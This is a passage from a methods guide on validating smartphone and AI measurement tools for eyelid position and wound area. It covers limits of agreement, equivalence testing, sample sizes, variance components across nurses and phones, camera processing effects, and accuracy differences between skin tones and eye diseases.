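Logarithms don't work for MRD1, because zero has no logarithm. Chen and colleagues recorded 0 mm whenever the lid covered the light reflex.

### Two eyes, several wounds

A patient's two eyes have similar irises and often appear in the same photograph. If the program reads 0.3 mm too high on the right, it will probably read too high on the left as well. Sixty eyes from 30 people therefore contain less information than 60 eyes from 60 people. For estimating the bias, a rough guide is:

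effective number = eyes ÷ (1 + (eyes per patient − 1) × correlation between their errors)

If the correlation between a patient's two eyes is 0.5, 60 eyes from 30 patients count as 40 independent eyes. Measurements of several ulcers on one patient, or of one ulcer photographed at several visits, can also be correlated and would then count as fewer independent measurements.

The tester can avoid the problem by using one eye per patient, chosen by a rule fixed in advance. To use all the data, the tester can resample whole patients. *Contactless and continuous monitoring of respiratory rate in a hospital ward* simulated 10,000 trials by drawing patients at random, with repeats allowed, and then drawing readings from each one. It calculated limits of agreement for every simulated trial and used the middle 95% of the results as the confidence intervals. *Application of Mixed Effects Limits of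 Agreement* instead uses a mixed-effects model, which estimates the separate sources of variation directly.

Some researchers count repeated readings from the same person as separate observations. In *A novel method for the remote measurement of trismus in clinical trials*, a study of jaw opening measured with phone cameras, the team planned to take two readings from each of 50 people to reach 100 observations. They argued that with so few readings per person, the limits of agreement would hardly differ from those for independent readings. That may be true of the limits, but their confidence intervals still depend on having 50 people, not 100.

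Averaging causes a different problem. If the clinic averages two program readings and two surgeon readings for each lid before comparing them, some of the error cancels and the limits look too good for anyone who takes one photograph. Bland and Altman's correction is:

SD for single readings = √(SD of averaged differences² + ¼ s₁² + ¼ s₂²)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the SDs of the differences between repeat measurements by each method. If both are 0.4 mm, averaging the repeats would reduce the example's SD from 0.6 to 0.53 mm, and the correction returns it to 0.6 mm.

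### Testing against a preset limit

For the referral decision, errors of up to about 0.6 mm in 95% of patients would be acceptable. The example program's limits of agreement are −1.08 to 1.28 mm, so it fails that test and no further calculation is needed. Suppose the clinic instead uses the program for an easier task, distinguishing lids at 1 mm from lids at 4 mm, and accepts differences of up to 1.5 mm in either direction.

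The limits of agreement now lie inside the acceptable range, but with 30 patients the outer ends of their confidence intervals are −1.46 and 1.66 mm. Because 1.66 mm is beyond the acceptable 1.5 mm, the clinic has not yet shown that the program is good enough. Lu and colleagues treat this as an equivalence test, in which the tool is assumed to disagree too much unless both outer ends fall inside the preset acceptable range.

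The more familiar significance test starts by assuming that the average difference is zero. With 30 patients, a bias of 0.1 mm gives p = 0.37, so the clinic could report "no significant difference" between the program and the surgeon. With 300 patients and the same errors, p would be 0.004, and the program would look worse only because the study was larger.

Researchers often take a non-significant result as proof of equality. Zaki, Bulgiba and colleagues (2013), in *A Systematic Review of Statistical Methods Used to Test for Reliability*, found that comparing averages was the second most common method in 42 reliability studies, after the ICC. *Comparative Analysis of Mathematical Models and App-Based Measurement*, a study of wounds on captive elephants, reported no significant difference between five methods of measuring area (p = 0.93), although the average was 52.3 with a ruler and 35.0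 with one of the formulas. Connor and colleagues called the phone's repeatability comparable to OCT's because the difference had a p-value of 0.071, although the phone's repeat readings varied about 50% more (0.069 mm versus 0.045 mm).

An equivalence test on the average difference can also be misleading. The 90% confidence interval for the example's bias runs from −0.09 to 0.29 mm, so the program would pass a test for a bias of no more than 0.3 mm, even though individual readings could be wrong by more than a millimetre.

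The number of patients a study needs depends on the question it has to answer. If it only has to estimate the limits of agreement, the number can be chosen from how precise those limits need to be. In *How can I decide the sample size for a study of agreement*, Bland usually recommends 100 patients, which estimates each limit to within about 0.34 SDs, or 0.2 mm in the example. With 200 patients the margin would be 0.14 mm, and with 12 it would be a full SD. *Validation of the Posture Analyzing and Virtual Reconstruction (PAViR) System*, a study of leg angles measured from photographs, used this approach. The researchers wanted limits accurate to 0.2°, a tenth of their acceptable difference of 2°, and calculated that they needed 54 people. They also argued that statistical power, the chance that a study reaches the conclusion it is designed to test, does not apply to this kind of analysis.

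Lu and colleagues disagree, and their argument is stronger for a study that must end in a pass or a fail. A sample size chosen only for precision may give a good tool about an even chance of passing. In the example, 100 patients would put the upper end at 1.48 mm if the bias and SD were exactly as expected, but a slightly larger bias or SD would push it past 1.5 mm. For an 80% chance of passing, their table gives 128 patients if the true bias is 0.06 mm and 203 if it is 0.12 mm.

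The required number of patients rises steeply as a tool's error approaches the limit. For the referral decision's limit of 0.6 mm, testing an unbiased program with an SD of 0.2 mm requires 33 patients. If the SD is 0.3 mm, which only just meets the limit, the test requires 19,152. The developer of such a program should improve it before recruiting patients.

Other statistics need their own sample size calculations. *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance* gives an example in which estimating an expected ICC of 0.70 to within 0.05 requires 401 observations. *How can I decide the sample size for a repeatability study* explains that the precision of the standard error of measurement depends on both the number of patients and the number of repeat readings. Two readings from each of 30 patients estimate it only to within about 25%, while two from each of 100 patients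 estimate it to within 14%.

### Three validations from 2021

*mHealth App for Pressure Ulcer Wound Assessment*, the imitoMeasure study, is the most useful of the three for a clinic because it reports the minimal detectable change. Twelve doctors and nurses measured 61 pressure ulcers. The ulcers ranged from 0.2 to 49.2 cm², so a high ICC was almost guaranteed. The ICC between raters was nearly the same on flat skin (0.99) and curved skin (0.97), but the minimal detectable change was 23% on flat skin and 43% on curved skin.

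These thresholds use 90% confidence. At 95%, the overall figure for two raters rises from 35% to 42%. The choice of confidence level also changes the earlier verdict on the ulcer claim, which assumed 95%. The researchers calculated the error in area directly as 7.4% with one rater and 15% with two, so the app's error slightly exceeds the 7% limit even with one nurse.

The researchers described the bias relative to tracings on film, −0.8 cm², as close to zero, but it is about a sixth of the median ulcer area of 4.7 cm². Other researchers have since used the app to judge treatments. *Treatment with Umbilical Cord Blood Platelet Lysate Gel Improves Healing* used it to measure diabetic foot ulcers over several months. By then, the app took a picture only after the user had corrected the phone's position and angle. This requirement may reduce the differences between raters, but users still drew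 the outlines by hand.

In *Clinical validation of an artificial intelligence-enabled wound imaging mobile application*, Chan, Chan and colleagues tested CARES4WOUNDS, an app that finds the wound's edge itself, on diabetic foot ulcers. The app's maker provided some of the funding. A nurse traced each ulcer, and a coordinator photographed it three times with each of three iPhones. The ICCs between the nurse's and the app's area measurements ranged from 0.87 to 0.93.

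The 547 photographs came from only 28 patients over 75 clinic visits, so the sample was effectively smaller than it looks. Chan and colleagues based the sample size on the number of photographs needed to distinguish a correlation of 0.2 from zero, but two measurements of the same wound should correlate far more strongly than that. They also excluded 128 photographs, almost one in five, because the app had outlined the wound badly, and corrected some other outlines by hand. The ICCs therefore don't reflect many of the app's failures.

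The nurse's areas were 13% to 25% larger than the app's. Chan and colleagues attributed this difference to multiplying length by width and called it "not significant" over a large number of images. But they also reported that the nurse measured area by counting squares inside a tracing, so multiplying length by width doesn't explain the difference.

The published results don't include limits of agreement, but rearranging the ICC formula gives a rough estimate. For the first phone, the SD of the differences is about 5.5 cm² and the limits are about −13 to +9 cm², for wounds with a median area of 3.1 cm². The largest wounds probably account for most of that width, and limits on a log scale would have been much more informative.

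A later study of pressure injuries in intensive care shows that the ICC alone is little guide to the size of measurement errors. In *Development and preliminary clinical validation of a mobile health application*, the ICC for area between nurses and an iPhone app was 0.90, similar to the CARES4WOUNDS results, but the same backwards calculation gives limits of only about −2.5 to +1.8 cm². The wounds in this later study varied much less in size, so the app needed far smaller errors to reach a similar ICC. Reviewers still repeat the earlier result; *Advancing Diabetic Foot Ulcer Care*, for example, describes the 28-patient study among smartphone tools for diabetic feet.

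Chen and colleagues published limits of agreement of ±0.94 mm for their eyelid program's MRD1 measurements, along with a correlation of 0.91 and an ICC of 0.90. They concluded that the program was equivalent to manual measurement and might be better, but they had not set an acceptable difference or run an equivalence test. With 82 test eyes, each limit is uncertain by about 0.18 mm, so the program could pass only if the clinic accepted differences of up to about 1.1 mm.

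Little of that spread comes from the doctors' readings. They measured in steps of 0.25 mm and their readings differed by an average of 0.007 mm, so they must have recorded the same value for about 97% of eyes. This is remarkably close, given that Chen and colleagues cite differences of up to 0.5 mm between clinicians. Reading the same photographs may have helped the two doctors agree.

The way Chen and colleagues divided the data may also have made the program look better than it is. A fair test uses only people whose eyes were not used to develop the program. The 822 eyes belonged to 411 people, and Chen and colleagues describe splitting the photographs at random, without mentioning any step to keep a person's two eyes together. If they took no such step, then for about nine in ten of the test eyes, the same person's other eye was used to develop the program.

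Nam, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Development of a neural network-based automated eyelid measurement system*, reported high agreement between automated and manual measurements in 300 people. A third had ptosis, a third had Graves' orbitopathy (a thyroid-related disease that often raises the lids), and a third were controls. The participants' MRD1 readings had an SD of 1.7 mm, compared with 1.21 mm among Chen and colleagues' volunteers. With the same measurement error, that wider spread would raise an ICC of 0.90 to about 0.95.

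## Repeating the measurement across phones, operators and lighting

Running a wound app twice on the same photograph shows little about how much its readings will vary in a clinic. The height of the phone, the position of the reference card, the direction of the light and the patient's position all change between visits. A neural network can also draw different outlines on two photographs that look alike to a person. Measuring this variation requires taking repeated photographs of the same wound.

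Prakalapakorn, Weinert and Stinnett (2021), in *Photographic assessment of eyelid position using a simple measurement tool*, tested how much eyelid measurements change when a new photograph is taken. They photographed 70 children and teenagers with a phone, using a ruler fixed to a spectacle frame for scale. An ophthalmologist and a non-ophthalmologist then measured the eyelids on the photographs by hand. For 20 of the participants, they repeated the clinical examination and the photographs on the same day. The table gives the ICC for each comparison.

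| Measurement | Two graders, same photographs | New photographs | Repeated clinical examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRD1 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Height of the eye opening | 0.94 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| Levator function | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.94 |

For MRD1, about 4% of the variation in readings came from differences between graders and about 26% from differences between one photograph and the next. Only having two people mark the same photographs would have missed most of the error.

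It's less certain that photographs are worse than a clinical examination. *Effectiveness of smartphone technology for detection of paediatric ocular diseases* (Vijendran, Alok and colleagues, 2025), a review that includes the study, gives 95% confidence intervals for new photographs and for repeated examinations. The two intervals overlap for MRD1 (0.57 to 0.85 and 0.78 to 0.93) but not for the height of the eye opening (0.15 to 0.65 and 0.67 to 0.89). All four are probably too narrow, because their widths are consistent with a calculation that treated the 20 participants' 40 eyes as independent.

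Some of the variation between photographs was probably real movement of the lid. A photograph captures a single instant, whereas an examiner can wait for a blink to pass or a brow to relax. If the clinic refers patients based on a single photograph, it still has to count this movement as error. It could reduce the error by averaging readings from several photographs.

To repeat a measurement properly, the nurse removes the card, puts the phone down and lets the patient relax, then sets everything up again. A burst of pictures taken within a second is not a fair repeat, because the card, angle and light stay the same.

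### Separating the nurse from the phone

A crossed design can separate differences between operators from differences between phones. Every operator photographs every patient with every phone, at least twice. Because all operators use each phone equally often, a difference between phones cannot distort the comparison between operators.

In this invented example, two nurses photograph three ulcers with two phones, twice each. Areas are in square centimetres.

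| Ulcer | Nurse A, phone 1 | Nurse A, phone 2 | Nurse B, phone 1 | Nurse B, phone 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0, 7.4 | 8.0, 7.2 | 8.6, 8.2 | 8.4, 9.2 |
| 2 | 9.6, 8.8 | 9.4, 9.8 | 10.0, 10.8 | 11.0, 10.6 |
| 3 | 11.0, 11.4 | 12.0, 11.2 | 12.6, 12.2 | 12.4, 13.2 |

The tester can split the variation into four parts, called variance components:

1. **Repeat.** Subtract the two readings in each cell, square the differences and average them, then halve the result. Half the differences are 0.4 and half are 0.8, so the variance is 0.40 ÷ 2 = 0.20.
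2. **Nurse.** Nurse A's readings average 9.4 and Nurse B's average 10.6. The variance is half the squared difference, 1.2² ÷ 2 = 0.72.
3. **Phone.** The phones average 9.8 and 10.2, so the variance is 0.4² ÷ 2 = 0.08.
4. **Patient.** The ulcers average 8, 10 and 12, which have a variance of 4.

A full analysis also subtracts the repeat error that remains in these averages, but here that changes the figures by only about 0.02.

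The clinic can add up the components that will vary in its own work. The last column shows the minimal detectable change, which is 2.77 times the typical error.

| What changes between readings | Error variance | Typical error of one reading | Minimal detectable change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the photograph | 0.20 | 0.45 cm² | 1.2 cm² |
| The phone as well | 0.28 | 0.53 cm² | 1.5 cm² |
| The nurse as well | 0.92 | 0.96 cm² | 2.7 cm² |
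| The nurse and the phone as well | 1.00 | 1.00 cm² | 2.8 cm² |

For an ulcer of 10 cm², the typical error is 10% when both the nurse and the phone can change, above the 7% limit in the ulcer claim. Keeping the same phone barely reduces the error. Keeping the same nurse reduces it to about 5%, even if the phone changes. The clinic could not have chosen between these rules from the 10% figure alone.

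A real study needs far more than the two nurses used here to explain the arithmetic. With two, the true variance between nurses could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth of the estimate to many times the estimate. With ten, the true standard deviation between nurses would probably be between 0.7 and 1.8 times the estimate.

If the claim names the only two phones that the clinic will use, the tester should report the difference between them, 0.4 cm², which the developer may be able to correct. A claim that covers any recent phone needs to be tested on many phones, for the same reason that it needs to be tested with many nurses.

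Two of the ten nurses can photograph each patient's ulcer, so that it isn't left uncovered while all ten take 40 photographs. If the pairs change from patient to patient, a mixed-effects model can still separate the sources of error. The order of nurses and phones should be random, because an uncovered wound may dry or bleed, and in a fixed order the effect would be mistaken for error from the last phone. The model may also need a term for differences that vary between patients, for instance if one nurse includes the pale rim only on large ulcers.

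The wound-model study by Kumar and colleagues did not cross scanning session with wound model, so it could not separate their effects. The researchers scanned some sites repeatedly in one session, all on two plastic models, and others across two sessions, all on a third. Repeat area measurements differed by a factor of up to 5.57 within a session but only up to 3.44 across sessions, the opposite of what the researchers expected. As they acknowledge, this may only show that the first two models were harder to scan.

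### What the operator adds

Operators introduce error through where they choose to measure and how they capture the image. In *Impact of Digital Guidance on Accuracy, Reliability, and Time Efficiency*, Musa, Guido-Sanz and colleagues (2025) studied the choice of where to measure. They asked 23 healthcare providers to measure the length, width and depth of six simulated wounds with a ruler or caliper, with unguided software and with guided software. Both software methods used 3D scans, but only the guided one helped providers identify the measurements.

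| Method | Accuracy | ICC between people | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler or caliper | 93.3% | 0.833 | 95 seconds |
| Software without guidance | 93.7% | 0.935 | 105 seconds |
| Software with guidance | 97.7% | 0.957 | 48 seconds |

Measuring on a screen instead of with a ruler made people more consistent but hardly more accurate, and it took slightly longer. Guidance then cut the error from 6.3% to 2.3% and more than halved the time. The ICCs can be compared because everyone measured the same six wounds, but they are uncertain because the sample is so small. The software starts from a finished 3D scan, so the results show little about how people hold a camera.

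Kumar and colleagues studied the capture itself, using 23 repeat scans. The scans came from one handheld 3D scanner, not a phone, and they outlined no wounds. Repeat areas could differ by a factor of 4.59, which fell to 2.13 when every scan was cropped to a standard region with a radius of 25 mm. They used these two figures to work out how much of the error came from capturing more or less of the surface. Taking the logarithm of each factor, dividing by 2.77 and squaring gives variances of 0.303 and 0.075, so the crop removed 75% of the variance. The scanner and the processing software together accounted for no more than the remaining quarter, so a better sensor would have helped little.

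A larger crop, with a radius of 40 mm, reduced the factor further, to 1.63, because the surface filled the whole crop circle. Every site then had nearly the same area, and the measurement no longer depended on the model. A tester who looks only at repeat readings would choose this crop, so a repeat study also needs to show that the tool can tell different patients apart.

The 75% doesn't apply to photographs in which an app outlines the wound, because extra skin in the frame adds nothing to the wound's area. Kumar and colleagues also had 25 smartphone scans, but left them out because the files were not in a suitable format. A tester could still use the method of controlling one source of error and measuring again, for example by having nurses take ten photographs by hand and ten with the phone on a stand. The drop in variance would show how much the handling contributes.

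In *Validation of Smartphone-Based Photogrammetric 3D Body Scanning for Automated Anthropometric Measurements*, Cheng, Feng and colleagues (2026) scanned a rigid mannequin 15 times, deliberately varying the distance from 0.7 to 2.3 m and the number of photographs from 20 to 62. For each scan, an operator walked round the mannequin taking overlapping phone pictures, which the PolyCam app combined into a 3D model. The team also measured the mannequin 15 times with a tape.

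| Circumference | Phone, average | Tape, average | Phone, SD | Tape, SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hip | 850.9 mm | 854.4 mm | 9.5 mm | 2.0 mm |
| Waist | 644.3 mm | 642.1 mm | 6.6 mm | 0.8 mm |
| Calf | 332.2 mm | 329.6 mm | 4.6 mm | 0.6 mm |
| Wrist | 154.7 mm | 154.1 mm | 4.6 mm | 2.2 mm |

The methods' averages were within 3.5 mm of each other and did not differ significantly, but the phone readings were two to eight times as variable. Two phone scans of an unchanged waist could differ by about 18 mm, compared with 2 mm for two tape measurements.

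Varying both the distance and the number of photographs makes 18 mm a realistic figure for untrained users. But the published results don't separate the two effects, so they don't show what users should do differently. A crossed design could separate them by, say, taking sets of 20 and 60 photographs at each of three distances.

The same study also measured pregnant participants, but those results provide little evidence about repeatability. Each person had two or three scans per visit, and the team kept only the best one. The team also rescaled every phone scan to match the width of a scan from a commercial body scanner, which removed much of any scale error. A home user would have neither a choice of scans nor a second scanner. Waist size also grew by about 116 mm on average between visits, which was large enough to show up anyway.

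### Changing the phone and the light

The clearest evidence on changing devices comes from eKare inSight, an app that outlines wounds automatically and needs no marker. In *Reliability of an AI-powered Application Across Different Mobile Devices*, Swerdlow, Lo and Armstrong used it on 42 wounds with an iPhone 12, an iPhone 13 mini and an iPad mini fitted with a depth sensor. The ICC was 0.997 when the same examiner repeated a reading and 0.998 between examiners using the iPhone 13 mini.

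The wounds ranged from 0.2 to 23 cm², and such a wide range makes a high ICC easier to reach. With this spread of areas, an ICC of 0.997 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.3 cm², or 7% of the average wound area of 4.3 cm². The same error would be 30% of a 1 cm² ulcer, though the error is probably smaller for small wounds.

Only the difference between the iPhone 13 mini and the iPad was statistically significant (p = 0.049). It averaged about 0.05 cm², since the reported effect size of 0.01 means a hundredth of the spread in wound areas. The p-value implies that the differences for individual wounds had a standard deviation of roughly 0.1 to 0.3 cm², no larger than the differences between repeat readings. Changing the device therefore seems to add little error with this app. But all three devices were made by Apple and ran the same software, so an error in how the software outlines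 wounds could affect all three alike.

*Development and preliminary clinical validation of a mobile health application*, the study of pressure injuries in intensive care, also tested an Android device. Nurses photographed each wound three times with each system, from 40 to 65 cm away, at several angles and under various lighting conditions. The ICCs for repeated area measurements were 0.984 on iOS and 0.975 on Android, which correspond to typical errors of about 5% and 7% of the average area.

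The average wound area on iOS rose from 5.73 cm² in the first photograph to 5.84 in the second and 5.96 in the third, an increase of 4%. On Android it rose from 5.61 to 5.82 cm² in the second photograph and stayed there in the third. If the nurses photographed the wound from the same angles in the same order each time, that could explain the rise, and a random order would have prevented it. The researchers compared each device with a nurse's measurements but did not report how much the two devices' measurements of the same wound differed.

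Colour differs far more between devices than these areas do. In *Region-Specific Calibration Achieves Excellent Inter-Device Reliability for Smartphone Dermatology*, Kang and Kim (2025) analysed photographs of 965 Korean faces taken with a phone, a tablet and a professional camera, which served as the reference. They scored colour differences on a scale where anything under 2 is clinically acceptable. The phone differed from the reference by 10.6 on average and the tablet by 13.3, and no pair of images scored under 2.

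They then calibrated the colours by recalculating red, green and blue as weighted sums of the original three values plus a constant, with the weights chosen for each device to match the reference camera. A second version used separate weights for the forehead, each cheek, the chin and the area between the eyebrows. The last two rows concern a skin-colour index, calculated from lightness and yellowness, that doctors use to sort skin into six types.

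| Result | Before calibration | One formula for the face | Separate formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour difference, phone | 10.6 | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| Colour difference, tablet | 13.3 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| Skin-colour index, ICC across devices | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Skin type differs from reference, phone | not reported | 45% | 28% |

The single formula removed 61% of the phone's colour difference and 74% of the tablet's but barely changed the ICC. Kang and Kim used the consistency form of the ICC, which ignores a constant bias. Even with an "excellent" ICC of 0.93, the phone still put more than a quarter of the facial areas in a different skin type from the reference, nearly always a neighbouring one.

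Kang and Kim also estimated how much of the variation in pre-calibration colour differences each factor explained. The part of the face explained 18% and the device 12%, while age and skin condition explained almost nothing. About two thirds remained unexplained.

The 12% combines the effects of device and lighting, because the reference camera was in a room with lighting equipment while the phone and tablet were under ordinary ceiling lights in a waiting room. Comparing the phone with the tablet comes closer to isolating the hardware, since both were in the same room, and they still differed by 7.4. To separate the two effects, the team would have had to use all three devices in both rooms. A calibration fitted in this waiting room might also fail in another, since the researchers did not test it under different lighting.

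Colour can affect a size measurement if the network relies on it to find the wound's edge. Colour can also affect human graders. Zeng, Kalaycioglu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Image-Level Acne Severity Grading via EfficientNet-B0 Transfer Learning and Grad-CAM*, cite a large study in which dermatologists' level of agreement about acne differed between iPhone and Android photographs, even when the cameras had similar specifications. That study attributed the difference to how the phones process colour.

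### Changes inside the phone

A phone heavily processes a picture before the app receives it. The phone chooses a lens and an exposure, and its software then reduces noise, adjusts brightness and colour, sharpens edges and compresses the file. *SloMoDeblur (2025)*, which describes a set of blurred photographs made with a single iPhone 15 Pro, warns that other manufacturers' phones may process images differently.

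Many phones have several rear lenses and may switch between them automatically, for example when the camera moves close to the skin. A marker beside the wound still gives the right scale, but a wide-angle lens can stretch shapes near the edge of the picture. An app that uses a depth sensor needs the focal length of the lens that took the picture. If it uses a value 5% too high, every length will be about 5% too short. The app should lock the lens and turn off digital zoom.

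Automatic exposure responds to everything in the frame, so a large white dressing can make the phone darken the picture, which may hide the pale rim of a healing ulcer. Sharpening adds thin light and dark fringes along edges. If these fringes moved the detected edge of a circular 10 cm² ulcer outwards by two pixels, at 0.1 mm per pixel, the measured area would grow by about 2%. A two-pixel shift at the eyelid, at 0.05 mm per pixel, would change MRD1 by 0.1 mm. Colour processing could cause much larger errors if it made the network label healthy skin as wound.

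Keeping the light and the camera position fixed doesn't make phones interchangeable. *Controlled-illumination smartphone imaging for quantitative turbidity measurement and cross-device transfer (2026)* describes a test of phones measuring the cloudiness of water under controlled light. A second phone, a Huawei, gave readings that were too low, and the error grew as the water became cloudier. Calibration corrected only part of the error. The experiment could not identify the cause, and measuring cloudiness doesn't involve outlining an edge, as some clinical measurements do, but the result shows how a new phone can introduce a proportional bias.

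A software update can change how the same phone processes photographs. Forensic researchers look for such changes because each camera sensor leaves a faint noise pattern that can link a photograph to the phone that took it. In *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones?*, Loison, Bammey and colleagues (2026) compared these patterns in 1,200 photographs from 30 recent phones. On the iPhone 17 Pro Max, the scores for matching a photograph to a phone were distributed differently under iOS 26.1 than under 26.0.1 and 26.2.

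An update may have altered the processing, but Loison and colleagues point out that the scenes photographed could also explain the difference in noise patterns between software versions. The photographs for each version came from only two to four phones belonging to different people, so the phones differed too. In a crossed test, the same phones would photograph the same scene before and after an update. The researchers measured only noise patterns, so their results don't show that an update changes a wound's measured area.

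They also found that a phone's model name is a poor guide to how it produced a picture. When they sorted photographs by resolution, lens, software version and the types of information stored in the file, they found 48 combinations for the iPhone 17 Pro Max alone. Not every combination means different processing, but "we used an iPhone 17" is too vague for a validation report. The file usually records the focal length, digital zoom and software version, so the tester can save these details with every reading.

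A tester can check many of these effects without patients. The tester fixes the phone on a stand above a realistic wound model with a marker beside it, takes ten photographs, changes one setting and takes ten more. The settings to try include each lens, a brighter and a dimmer exposure, and warm and cool light. If the average measured area changes by more than the scatter within each set can explain, the tester should lock that setting in the app or include it in the patient study. A plain printed disc is less suitable than a wound model because its sharp black edge can stay visible under changes in colour and exposure that would hide the edge of a real wound.

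## Checking performance across patient groups

Suppose a clinic tests a wound app on 100 patients, 50 with lighter skin and 50 with darker skin. On average, the app reads 6% too high in the first group and 6% too low in the second, and the errors within each group have an SD of 8%. Across all 100 patients, the average error is zero because the two groups' errors cancel, so the app appears to have no bias.

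| Patients | Bias | SD of errors | Limits of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 0% | 10% | −19.6% to +19.6% |
| Lighter skin | +6% | 8% | −9.7% to +21.7% |
| Darker skin | −6% | 8% | −21.7% to +9.7% |

The gap between the groups can change who gets treated, even though it shows up in the top row only as a little extra scatter, which looks like random error. Suppose a clinic offers a treatment for ulcers of at least 4 cm². A lighter-skinned patient with an ulcer of 3.8 cm² typically gets a reading of 4.03 cm² and qualifies. A darker-skinned patient with a larger ulcer, 4.2 cm², typically gets a reading of 3.95 cm² and does not qualify.

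The errors would cancel out of a healing rate if they stayed at 6% of the wound's area, but an edge error takes up a larger share of the area as a wound shrinks. If the app draws the border of a 10 cm² ulcer about half a millimetre outside the true edge in the first group and the same distance inside it in the second, it will measure a true 53% fall in area as 52% in the first group and 54% in the second, on opposite sides of the healing threshold.

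Bias shifts a group's readings in one direction, which leads to the same wrong decision across the group, though a developer can often correct it once it is known. A wider spread causes mistakes in both directions, so the clinic has to see a larger change before it can be confident that a wound is healing. Unusable readings mean repeat photographs, delays or another trip to the clinic. They are also left out of the accuracy figures, so a tool can look equally accurate in two groups while giving one of them far fewer readings. The tester should report bias, spread and the proportion of unusable readings for each group. An average error that ignores direction doesn't separate bias from spread, because "6%" could mean that every reading is 6% too high or that half are 6% too high and half are 6% too low.

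### Why some patients are harder to measure

Software finds a wound's edge partly by the difference in colour between wound and skin. That difference can be small on any skin, such as where a pale healing rim meets pale skin or a dark scab meets dark skin. In *Exploring the Impact of Skin Color on Skin Lesion Segmentation*, Paxton, Kapo and colleagues (2026) tested three networks that outline moles and other skin lesions in pictures taken through a dermoscope, a magnifying skin camera. Overall skin tone was only weakly related to the quality of the outlines, with correlations mostly below 0.2. Low contrast between lesion and skin was associated with larger errors in all three networks. Most of the patients had light skin, so the weak correlation is limited evidence about very dark skin, but the link between contrast and error is a good reason to record contrast as well as skin tone.

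The rules that software uses to turn an outline into a measurement can fail when anatomy is unusual, for example if a swollen lid hides the corner of the eye. Age also matters, because loose skin may hang over an older person's lid edge, and a program that assumes an adult iris width will overestimate an infant's measurements.

In very small ulcers, a small error at the edge causes a large percentage error in area. A border drawn 1 mm too far out adds 39% to the area of a circular ulcer of 1 cm². Finally, a network's training data may not have included patients like these. *Artificial Intelligence in Burn and Wound Care*, a review, notes that networks for judging burn depth often do worse on images from different cameras, lighting conditions or patient populations. These tend to change together when a tool moves to a new hospital, so it is hard to tell which one caused the decline.

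### Eyelids in health and disease

Nahass and colleagues trained their eyelid program on 2,015 photographs of celebrities with healthy eyes. They then tested it on 827 photographs of healthy people, 113 of people with thyroid eye disease and 155 of people with craniofacial conditions, which affect the shape of the skull and face. Eyes in the two patient groups look quite different from those in the training photographs. Annotators outlined the eyes by hand for the reference. The team converted both sets of outlines to millimetres using the same formulas and assumed iris width, so the errors below come from outlining alone. They are average errors that ignore whether a measurement was too large or too small.

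| Group | Photographs | MRD1 | Between inner eye corners | Between outer eye corners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 827 | 0.32 mm | 1.49 mm | 4.41 mm |
| Thyroid eye disease | 113 | 0.39 mm | 1.11 mm | 2.39 mm |
| Cleft | 13 | 0.21 mm | 0.97 mm | 1.29 mm |
| Craniosynostosis (skull bones fused early) | 11 | 0.22 mm | 1.01 mm | 1.80 mm |
| Facial asymmetry | 12 | 0.14 mm | 0.60 mm | 1.30 mm |
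| Named syndromes | 69 | 0.41 mm | 0.91 mm | 1.40 mm |
| Other craniofacial | 50 | 0.37 mm | 0.74 mm | 1.53 mm |

On these figures, disease made surprisingly little difference to the error in MRD1. The largest error, 4.41 mm, was in healthy faces, but that figure needs some caution. A second table, limited to photographs that an older program could also read, gives healthy faces an error of 3.60 mm between the inner corners of the eyes and 1.37 mm between the outer corners, so one of the tables may have the two distances swapped. Whichever distance it belongs to, the large error varied little from face to face, which suggests a consistent bias.

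To judge whether the errors were acceptable, Nahass and colleagues had five annotators mark the same 100 photographs. The annotators' MRD1 values had an SD of 0.54 mm, which corresponds to an average error of about 0.43 mm, and the program's error was below that average in every group. For the distance between the outer corners, the annotators' SD was 1.09 mm, and the program's error exceeded it in every group. But all 100 photographs showed healthy eyes. Annotators may disagree more about a swollen or misshapen lid, so the comparison is least reliable for the patients who most need accurate measurements. The annotators' SD of 0.54 mm is also a lenient standard for a referral decision that requires an SD of no more than 0.3 mm.

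A bigger problem is that the errors in the table are for the average of the two eyes. If the program reads one lid too high and the other too low, the average can still be right. In the second table, which gives each eye separately, the MRD1 error for facial asymmetry was 0.49 mm on the right and 0.52 mm on the left, compared with 0.14 mm for the average. The right-eye figure covers all the photographs in the group, so missing readings don't explain its larger error. Averaging two independent errors of 0.5 mm would leave an error of about 0.35 mm, so either the errors in the two eyes were often in opposite directions or the tables were calculated differently. A surgeon treating an asymmetrical face needs to know the difference between the lids, which the average doesn't show.

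The error for each eye was 0.57 mm in people with thyroid eye disease, compared with 0.30 to 0.35 mm in healthy people. The averaged figures mostly hide this gap.

The older program, PeriorbitAI, was developed on standardised photographs. On average, it gave valid readings for 85% of the photographs of healthy people, 84% of those showing craniofacial conditions and only 59% of those showing thyroid eye disease. The newer program gave a reading for every photograph.

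Nahass and colleagues compared the two programs' accuracy only on photographs for which PeriorbitAI gave a valid reading. This is a fair test of which program measures the same photographs better, and the newer one nearly always did. But it is a poor way to compare patient groups, because it leaves out the photographs on which PeriorbitAI failed. Those were probably the harder ones, and far more of them came from the thyroid group. If 80% of PeriorbitAI's valid readings in each group were accurate enough for clinical use, 68% of healthy people would get an accurate enough reading, compared with only 47% of people with thyroid eye disease.

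Valid readings could also have large errors. In patients with named syndromes, PeriorbitAI's measurement of the distance between the outer corners of the eyes was off by an average of 26 mm.

It isn't clear that the disease caused the failures. Clinic staff photographed the thyroid patients with smartphones during routine visits, a trained photographer took the craniofacial pictures, and the healthy faces came from a research database. To separate the effects of disease from those of photography, the team would need to photograph healthy people in the same clinic with the same phones.

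### Recording skin tone

Many studies sort patients by Fitzpatrick type, from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). The scale describes how skin responds to the sun, so a person's type can be a poor description of their skin colour. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) notes that the scale was developed mainly for white populations. The newer Monk scale has ten tones chosen to cover the world's range of skin colours.

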